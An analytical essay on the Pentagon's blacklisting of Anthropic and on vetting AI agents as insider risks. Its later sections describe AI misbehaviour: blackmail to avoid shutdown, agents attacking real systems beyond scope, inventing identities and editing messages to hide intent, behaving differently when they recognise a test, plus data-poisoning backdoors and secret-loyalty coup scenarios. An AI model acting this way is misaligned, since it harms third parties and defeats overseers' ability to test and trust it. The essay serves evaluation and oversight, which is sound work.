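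Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a caterer at an American base from using Claude to plan its menus. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

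In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and his department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. No American company had publicly received such a designation before, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the legal notice of its designation later that day.

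### Why one designation fell and the other survived

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court because the two laws provide different routes of appeal. It won the first case and lost the second.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
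| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, two to one, on 25 September 2026 |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. Congress passed that law in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks through a global supply chain. The department's instructions had described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

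The department's evidence was also thin. In a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic showed that it could not see, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems, and the government did not dispute this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had spoken to the press.

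Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. She found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that Section 3252 gave him no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. The threat of the Defense Production Act and Michael's email of 4 March counted against the claim that officials feared sabotage.

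The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended mainly on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges thought the law applied to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of why.

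On this reading, it was enough that Anthropic trained the next model; the government did not need to show that the company could access one already deployed. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused requests from government users. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic later resolved those problems. In the best-documented case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version.

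The difference between the two laws explains why the courts could disagree about the definition, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Mondaq points out that both cases rested on the same basic facts, yet Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its views, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. There was evidence for both findings. The department insisted on the term for months, but Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" when he announced the penalty, and Michael complained in his memorandum that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

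The two courts also treated the lack of advance notice differently. The D.C. Circuit called it a harmless error, because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Michael's view, on the day the notice arrived, that the two sides were close to a deal.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that a contractor will now have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

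Her concern is reasonable because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the department could designate any of these developers, and the law would do little to determine which it chose. The court would still require officials to show a risk to national security, but judges seldom question such findings.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports the company's argument that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

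The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

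The surviving ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. Mondaq advises contractors that they need to remove Claude only from work for the department, and only after a contracting officer tells them to in writing. A company that makes missile parts could still use Claude for its payroll.

### Can a commander rely on a tool that may refuse?

Suppose a base commander uses an AI agent to sort radar tracks and launch interceptors during a drone attack. The drones have no crews, but one track might be a piloted aircraft. If the agent treats the launch as autonomous killing and stops, the commander can't argue with it or wait for its supplier to explain the contract. Katsas had this kind of failure in mind when he wrote that a defence system might "fail to engage".

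No list of forbidden uses can settle every such case in advance, so someone has to interpret it. If the supplier interprets it, a private company can affect an operation that elected leaders have ordered. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they wanted an exception. This would have made the ban more flexible, but a general would understandably dislike it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

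Anthropic also argued from reliability. A model that always fires when told to but sometimes mistakes an airliner for a drone is not reliable either. The supplier usually knows best how a model fails, because it trained and tested it. A manufacturer that says an aircraft is unsafe above a certain speed is not claiming a veto over the air force. Amodei similarly wrote to the department that the limits came from an understanding of how the models behave.

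This argument applies better to autonomous weapons than to surveillance. Claude might be very good at profiling Americans, and Anthropic's concern was largely that the government would be able to do too much, which is a moral and political objection. A company can still refuse to take part, as an engineer can refuse to work on a weapon, but it cannot claim special expertise about what the law should allow.

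The risk that a supplier's limit poses to an operation also depends on how the limit works. According to the California district court, Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy through the deployed software, and the model did not change unless someone replaced it. Any tendency to refuse would therefore have been present when the department tested the model. Testers could still miss it, as Judge Rao suggested at the May hearing when she called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they could also miss such a tendency in models whose suppliers accept every lawful use.

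The two sides disagreed less than their language suggested, since both accepted that Anthropic could decline work and that the department could hire someone else. Ending the contract would have been enough if other contractors' products had not also used Claude. The department had a fair reason to keep a model it distrusted out of weapons software supplied by another company, but no comparable reason to cut Anthropic off from all other business with those contractors.

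The penalty may also make suppliers less candid. The department needs AI companies to tell it what their models cannot safely do. A company that saw Anthropic lose its government work may say less about such weaknesses, which would widen the information gap between supplier and state. The D.C. Circuit would answer that Anthropic was penalised for refusing a term, not for giving a warning. A supplier could avoid the penalty by describing the danger and leaving the decision to the department, but it would then have to supply a model for a use that it believed would kill the wrong people.

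### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine learned how much power a supplier can have when it keeps control of a system in use. SpaceX began providing Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian forces soon depended on it to communicate and fly drones. Donors, foreign governments and SpaceX shared the cost.

In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet near Crimea with naval drones that used SpaceX's Starlink service. The service did not work there, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused an urgent request to switch it on. He later said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had cut off existing coverage, then corrected this to say Musk had declined to extend it.

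Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage that same month in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The company has admitted to restricting the use of Starlink for controlling drones. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that SpaceX had never intended the service as a weapon.

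Musk feared that an attack on Crimea could lead to nuclear war, which was a respectable reason to withhold coverage there, and no government contract obliged SpaceX to provide it. But Ukrainian commanders could not plan around limits that they learned of during an operation. Anthropic had put its limits in writing beforehand and had no way to switch off Claude Gov on the Department of Defense's networks. The department's fear of losing a tool mid-battle fits Starlink much better than Claude Gov.

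In June 2023 the department confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine. Such a contract can specify where the service must work and for whom, but if the supplier breaks it, the buyer still needs another network. In 2022 Ukraine had no comparable alternative.

### How hard was it to replace Claude?

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer with models on the government's classified networks, so the government at first had few alternatives to Claude. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the American campaign against Iran after the department had broken with Anthropic. The Post also reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

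Amodei had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The order of 5 March allowed 180 days, which would have ended on 1 September. Mondaq later reported that the department's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September.

On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the department was still using Claude, and he said, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities." Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces the exchange, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. RedState's summary of the appeal ruling, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Michael did not say that the department had removed Claude everywhere, so the replacement, which took at least six months by design, probably took longer.

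Replacing a model is slow. The new model needs computers to run on and approval for use on classified networks. Staff have to test it on their own tasks and rewrite the instructions and software connections they built for the old one. An intelligence unit that has learned when Claude tends to be wrong has to learn this again for the new model.

The government also had reasons to keep working with the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports in the California case, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, began using it within weeks. Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment". One part of the department was treating the company as a danger and another as a partner, much as the State Department kept ArmorGroup in Kabul while warning that the firm had put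 the embassy at risk.

The obvious remedy is to use several suppliers, as the department has tried to do since May. If one raises its price, goes bankrupt or refuses a task, another can take over. This reduces the hold-up problem that kept ArmorGroup in Kabul, and would have made the Anthropic dispute less urgent.

Contracts with several AI developers do not guarantee a working alternative. The department would have to keep a second model installed, approved and tested for each important task, and pay for both. The models may also share weaknesses, because their developers use similar methods and train on much of the same public text. And if all the models reach commanders through Palantir, the department would still depend on Palantir even if it could change models in a week.

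Competition also affects suppliers' willingness to set limits. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling his staff that at least one rival, probably xAI, would in effect promise the government, "We'll do whatever you want." A department with four suppliers can give the work to the least demanding one, which is useful if the others' limits are foolish but dangerous if nothing else would prevent a serious mistake.

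### Are contracts a poor substitute for legislation?

Tillipman argues that the United States has drifted into "regulation by contract". Officials and companies are settling questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons in private negotiations, when Congress should decide them in public. Unlike a statute, which would bind every agency and supplier, a contract binds only those who signed it, and they can change it whenever both agree.

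OpenAI's agreement shows that such terms can be fragile. The company negotiated it in a few days, and Altman later admitted that it was "rushed". After protests from users and from employees of OpenAI and Google, he announced new wording on social media on 2 March. Under the new wording, the department would not "intentionally" use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws.

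The word "intentionally" leaves a large gap in the terms. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer, and the results include detailed profiles of 3,000 Americans. The department could say that it was investigating the dealer and that the profiles were incidental. Even if OpenAI learned about the search, it would struggle to prove otherwise, because the published terms do not define domestic surveillance.

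Even a clear breach might have few consequences. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. Under an "other transaction" agreement, it may not have even that procedure. The company could try to end the agreement, but the surveillance would already have taken place. The people surveilled are not parties to the contract and may never learn that it happened.

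OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It says that it runs its models only in the cloud, where its own software can block forbidden uses and its cleared staff can monitor how the models are used. Such controls could stop a misuse as it happens, which a contract clause cannot do. They also give OpenAI more power over a working system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department accepted this after punishing Anthropic for limits that Anthropic could not technically enforce, possibly because OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and policy, which the government interprets, while Anthropic wanted limits of its own. If OpenAI's software ever blocks something that the department considers lawful, they will face the same disagreement that the department had with Anthropic.

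There are still good arguments for contracts. Congress is slow, and a 2023 act that named particular AI techniques would already look dated. A contract can be written for one system and one task, and officials can revise it after a few months of use. Existing statutes and the Constitution still apply to the government whatever a contract says. As long as Congress does nothing, a company's terms may be the only limit.

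Contracts have worked best for promises that someone can measure. The government could enforce Triple Canopy's contract because it required guards to hit 23 of 40 targets. A contract could require an AI model to identify vehicles correctly in a set share of test images, or a supplier to report a fault within three days. Contracts are a much worse way to decide how far a state may watch its own citizens, because neither the company nor the department speaks for those citizens and both have an interest in reaching a deal.

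The "any lawful use" clause makes legislation more important because it prevents suppliers from adding limits of their own, leaving only those in the law. American law places few limits on autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Department of Defense directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

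A statute would also help a cautious supplier. If Congress required a human decision before any AI system killed someone, a company could insist on one without losing work to a rival. The department would know the rule before it built its systems, and commanders would not have to work out which supplier's policy applied. Congress might choose a weaker rule than Anthropic wanted, or none, but voters could hold Congress responsible for that choice, which they cannot do with an AI company that sets its own terms of service.

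## What can take the place of a background check for an AI agent?

The investigator vetting Ruth Keller, the invented network engineer, could check her debts, her brother abroad and people who knew her. Suppose her employer hands half her work to an AI agent that can read the same logs and change the same settings. The agent has no debts, relatives or former colleagues, but it could damage the network as badly as Keller could.

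### Two proposals from personnel security

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that most American rules on insiders define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". An agency could watch Keller closely, ignore the AI agent working beside her and still comply with those rules. Three of the four authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and would probably gain work if the government took their advice.

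Their argument depends on an AI model's access, not on whether it can intend anything, because American policy already covers harm that an insider does by accident. AI models now have a lot of access. The Department of Defense's GenAI.mil platform alone has more than 1.3 million users, who can create agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend that the government test each model under hostile conditions that match its job, monitor it continuously, and add controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. They also want officials to set out in advance which behaviour would end a model's access, much as the 13 adjudicative guidelines do for people.

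Despite the gap in the rules, these systems do get some checks. Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, notes in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026) that the Pentagon's AI office tests whether systems perform as specified and that the National Security Agency has a centre for AI security. She thinks these offices do not address whether a system that works well and has not been hacked might still use its access in ways the agency using it never authorised. She would give that question to a counterintelligence officer who works for that agency, not for the supplier.

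Martin and Mercer propose describing human and AI insiders by the same five characteristics: intent, outside influence, covertness, timing and access. Suppose the agent on Keller's network deletes a week of security logs. An investigator using their scheme would ask:

- whether the agent's instructions or training pushed it to delete the logs, or it misread a command
- whether an outsider had planted an instruction in a file the agent read
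- whether the agent reported the deletion or hid it
- whether the fault was there from the start or appeared after an update
- whether the agent already had permission to delete logs or had obtained it along the way

If an outsider planted the instruction, the company needs to filter what the agent reads, but if the fault came from training, the company needs a different model. Martin and Mercer use the word "intent" carefully, since for an AI model it may mean only its design and instructions, or a pattern of behaviour that nobody planned.

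They also look for counterparts to the documents in a vetting file. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, resembles a CV. The country where the developer built the model resembles a person's nationality, and Australia treated DeepSeek roughly on that basis. The table lists the closest match for each part of a human check.

| Human check | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main weakness |
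|---|---|---|
| Identity | The exact model version, with its instructions, tools and filters | An office may use a different version from the one testers examined |
| History | Training data and later changes | Nobody can read all the data |
| Associates | Everyone who can alter the model | Someone at the developer could plant a hidden fault |
| Conduct | Tests before use | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
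| Renewal | New tests after each update | Updates may arrive faster than careful testing |

### Identity and training history

Identity should be the easiest part to check. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer can reduce to a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. An official who holds the file can compare codes to confirm that it is the one the testers examined. GAO doubted that anyone could be as sure about thousands of guards in Iraq. But if the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the customer has to trust the supplier about which version is in use.

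The same weights can also behave very differently under different instructions, tools and filters. A sound identity record would list the weights and all of these, and would be out of date once any of them changed.

An AI agent's history is much harder to check, because developers train models on more text than any investigator could read, and much of it comes from the open internet, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much harmful text an attacker would need to slip into the training data. The researchers came from several institutions, including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

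Researchers trained models of different sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on between 6 billion and 260 billion word fragments. They added documents to this text that trained the models to have a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. In the main experiment, a particular phrase made the model produce gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

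The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later, smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. The result matters to defence agencies because, according to a report cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Department of Defense data has already been used in fine-tuning.

The experiment tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than commercial ones, and producing gibberish on cue is simpler than sabotaging software on cue. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. But the result suggests that spot checks of training data would be nearly useless. If 250 poisoned documents were mixed with 250 million others, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least one.

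### Who can alter the model?

Martin and Mercer suggest training data as an AI system's closest equivalent to suspicious associates. The people who can change the model are a closer match, because they could influence it as a foreign intelligence service might influence Keller through her brother. These people, many of whom may never need a security clearance, include the engineers who train the model, the contractors who fine-tune it, any hacker who gets into the developer's systems, and the developer's executives.

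Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes the most extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025). The report warns that someone could give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public while advancing one person's interests.

In their main example, the head of an AI company has already replaced many of its researchers with obedient AI systems. He orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually an army buys the resulting systems. The army tests them and finds nothing wrong, and they act only when they are in a position to seize power. No other person needs to know about the plot, so he avoids the risk of recruiting human accomplices who might talk.

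All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, as Davidson and his co-authors accept. Their best evidence so far comes from experiments with "sleeper agents". Martin and Mercer describe how researchers trained models to misbehave covertly, for example only from a certain date, and then could not completely remove the behaviour with further training. But the researchers planted a simple response in a model they controlled. Passing a lasting loyalty through several generations of models would be much harder, and the experiments do not show whether anyone could do it.

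Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code that trained it. An auditor who can only question the finished product would probably never find what triggers a secret loyalty. The government would need to write this access into its contracts, and an auditor with much weaker technology than the developer's might still miss the loyalty. Forethought also recommends that security measures at AI companies apply to senior executives, and that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers so that one compromised company could not control all of it.

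An audit for secret loyalties would not help against a model that openly obeys one leader. Davidson and his co-authors address that danger separately, proposing a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

### What the tests have found

Because an AI agent's history and associates are so hard to check, vetting has to rely mostly on pre-deployment evaluation, which tests what a model can do and tends to do before anyone uses it. The best-known test of tendencies is Anthropic's 2025 experiment on "agentic misalignment", the company's term for an AI agent turning against the organisation it works for.

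Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. Claude read in the emails that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers then tried similar set-ups on 16 models from several developers, and most showed some tendency to blackmail. In other set-ups, models leaked confidential information.

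Graves reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had measured a blackmail rate "near zero" for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that training on the reasons for good behaviour worked much better than training on examples of it. The improvement may be real, but the experiment had become famous, and the newer model could have learned about it from its training data and recognised the test.

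AISI has since accidentally obtained evidence from outside a simulation. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks. It let them use the real internet to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts. In ten of these, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

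In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to press one volunteer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

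Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These are poor estimates of how often either model misbehaves, because the attempts affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's one out-of-bounds attempt used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

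AISI accepts part of the blame, because nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and faulty instructions in some runs implied that the task had no permitted solution. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond what was permitted.

In September AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, this time inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply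 probably didn't come from a human. After AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out everything but the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

In OpenAI's own tests of realistic browsing and office work, by contrast, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls. Both results can be right, because a model that works safely in a spreadsheet may still act unsafely when its task is to break into a network. An agency that wants an agent for cyber defence would therefore learn little from the office tests, which supports the advice of Pistillo and colleagues to test a model for the specific job.

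The conflicting results are also a reason to read more than a supplier's publicity. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the unfavourable outside findings, although the longer technical document released with the model described them. Socket sells protection against attacks of this kind, so it has an interest in publicising them.

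### How much can thousands of tests prove?

In the calculation about spies among 10,000 employees, an examiner had to find the few bad ones because people differ. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a fault that testers find in one copy exists in all of them. A fault that testers miss reaches every office that uses the model, whereas Keller's weakness for gambling would affect only one network.

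In return, testers can repeat an experiment on a model as often as they like, from exactly the same starting point. Let p be the true share of tasks in which the model does something harmful, and n the number of test runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all is:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent fails one run in 1,000 on average, the chance that it completes 3,000 runs without failing is about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 clean runs can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, whereas a vetting officer cannot make a comparable statement about a person.

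One harmful action in every 1,000 tasks may still be far too many. If each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users gave an agent one task a day, that rate would produce 1,300 harmful actions daily. Testers would need about 3.9 million clean runs to be equally confident of no more than one harmful action a day.

Realistic runs are also slow and expensive. AISI's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model in the test, 15.4 hours and cost $168. Three thousand such runs would cost about $500,000. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI gave each Astra model 12 runs, one of which was cut short by an unrelated fault.

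The calculation fails completely if the tests leave out whatever sets off the fault. A model with a backdoor could pass millions of runs in which nobody types the trigger phrase.

### When a model recognises a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as at work, but there is good evidence that some models do not. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

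Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider rules against deception before it acted, and covert misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this reasoning, covert behaviour became less common if the model treated the task as a test and more common if it did not. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the test.

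Reading a model's written reasoning is an imperfect way to detect this. Graves describes a newer method from Anthropic that translates some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method suggested that two Claude models recognised tests more often than their written answers showed. In one case, a model cheated on a training task while its internal activity appeared to be about avoiding detection. The translation is only partial, but it gives examiners a second source of evidence. They have nothing like it for human applicants, whose thoughts remain private even during a polygraph. OpenAI likewise concluded from its work on Astra that auditors need methods besides reading written reasoning.

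### The Irregular incidents

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. This happened repeatedly in exercises built by Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The internet connection was live because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

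| Model | What it did | What happened when signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised the system as real in all four runs, and continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used passwords stolen from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was not |
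| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Early in its reasoning, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Publishing the package required an account, which in turn required an email address. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting a phone number for the email sign-up before it found a provider that did not ask for one. Anthropic accepts that having to go to these lengths would probably have warned a human tester that something was wrong.

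OpenAI's models had the same trouble. In one of Irregular's exercises, a model broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then used passwords it found to operate the site.

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six bad ones, or about one in 23,500. But many of those runs may have offered no real target, so the figure is a poor guide to how the models behave when they can reach one. The company later found a fourth incident, also in an exercise built by Irregular. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and reported finding nothing else that was as serious. Using Claude to check Claude is practical at that scale, but the checker may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different suppliers to check each other.

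Anthropic has described the live internet connection as a misconfiguration, and in its first account it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That description is fair for the research model, which stopped, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four runs after recognising that the system was real.

The incidents also show how hard it would be to keep the AI equivalent of a criminal record. Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as AISI could maintain one. But the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, which are known only because Anthropic looked for them and published them. The American clearance system similarly relied on Aaron Alexis to report his own arrests.

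### Do contrived tests say anything about real work?

Critics reasonably object that these tests may not reflect real working conditions. The engineers who wrote the Kyle scenario gave the model a motive, a secret and a way to use it, which a real office may never do. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet and removed their filters. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the resulting attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". Pistillo and colleagues also accept that a model which misbehaves in a hostile test need not do so in ordinary use.

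But the conditions are less artificial for a military customer than for the public. A cyber unit that wants an agent to attack enemy networks cannot use filters that block hacking, and it will give the agent demanding tasks and powerful tools. The incidents resulted from ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong network setting and vague instructions, which staff at an army base could also make.

The complaint that invented scenarios reveal little about real work applies to a model's successes as well as its failures. A buyer can use a bad result to keep a model away from certain jobs or limit its access, but should not treat either kind of result as an estimate of how often the model will fail. AISI is similarly cautious about its July incident, saying it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

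### Who does the checking?

Developers know their models best and can test them long before anyone else, but they also want to sell them. Martin and Mercer compare the technology industry's funding of AI safety research with the tobacco industry's funding of research on smoking. The comparison is a little harsh on Anthropic, which told the victims of its models about break-ins the victims had not noticed, but a buyer cannot count on every supplier to do that.

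A state institute has nothing to sell, and AISI published its unfavourable results on Astra within weeks of the model's launch. But AISI depends on developers to let it test models early and without filters, and it has no power to stop a release. It also made serious mistakes in July. Nobody had set up a system to watch the exercise as it ran, so the agents spent days contacting real people before AISI's general security monitoring caught them. AISI now requires its staff to justify any internet access and is introducing live monitoring.

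Hired evaluators bring skills that many agencies lack, but they depend on the developer for income, as USIS depended on fees for finished cases. Because there are few such firms, one firm's mistake can affect several developers, as Irregular's faulty set-up affected both Anthropic and OpenAI. Irregular remained in the business and later published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that the model discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software. After the incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope, internet access and stopping conditions of outside tests.

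METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, may provide another check. AISI planned to have it review the July incident, and Anthropic was discussing a review that would include all the transcripts from its own incidents.

In the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies promised to accept outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the value of the promise depends on its terms. If the company chooses and pays the auditor and shows them only the public product, the auditor could easily miss a problem in the version that runs on a classified network. It would be better if the government chose the auditor and the company handed over its training records. The auditor would also need clearances, since the most relevant tests would use secret tasks. Graves points out that developers have technical knowledge that agencies lack, while agencies know the mission and hold the classified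 material.

### Checking again after each update

Test results for an AI agent can go out of date faster than a background check, because a supplier can replace a model overnight, while a person's character usually changes slowly. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. If an agency had based its network defences on Sol's results, they would have been badly out of date one model later.

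Help Net Security cautions against exaggerating the result because the simulated company had no security staff defending it, its network was small, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. None of these explains why Sol failed in the same exercise.

Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may examine an upgrade less carefully than the original model, even though new training data can change how the model behaves. Small edits also matter, because an office may add a line to the agent's instructions every week until nobody knows how the lines work together. A sensible rule would require new tests when the weights, instructions, tools or access change, with the most thorough tests for changes that could do the most harm.

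Even a careful test before release may miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model a 24-hour review before its staff could use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company, because long tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concludes that an organisation should release a model in stages and renew its authorisation repeatedly. This resembles the move from reinvestigating people every five years to vetting them continuously, and it depends on monitoring the agent at work.

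Frequent checks take up testers' time, and if approval takes months, staff will keep using an older model, which may be more dangerous. Among the three models in Anthropic's first account, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target. These were three separate accidents, not a controlled comparison, but an agency that had approved only Opus 4.7 would have been using the model that kept going.

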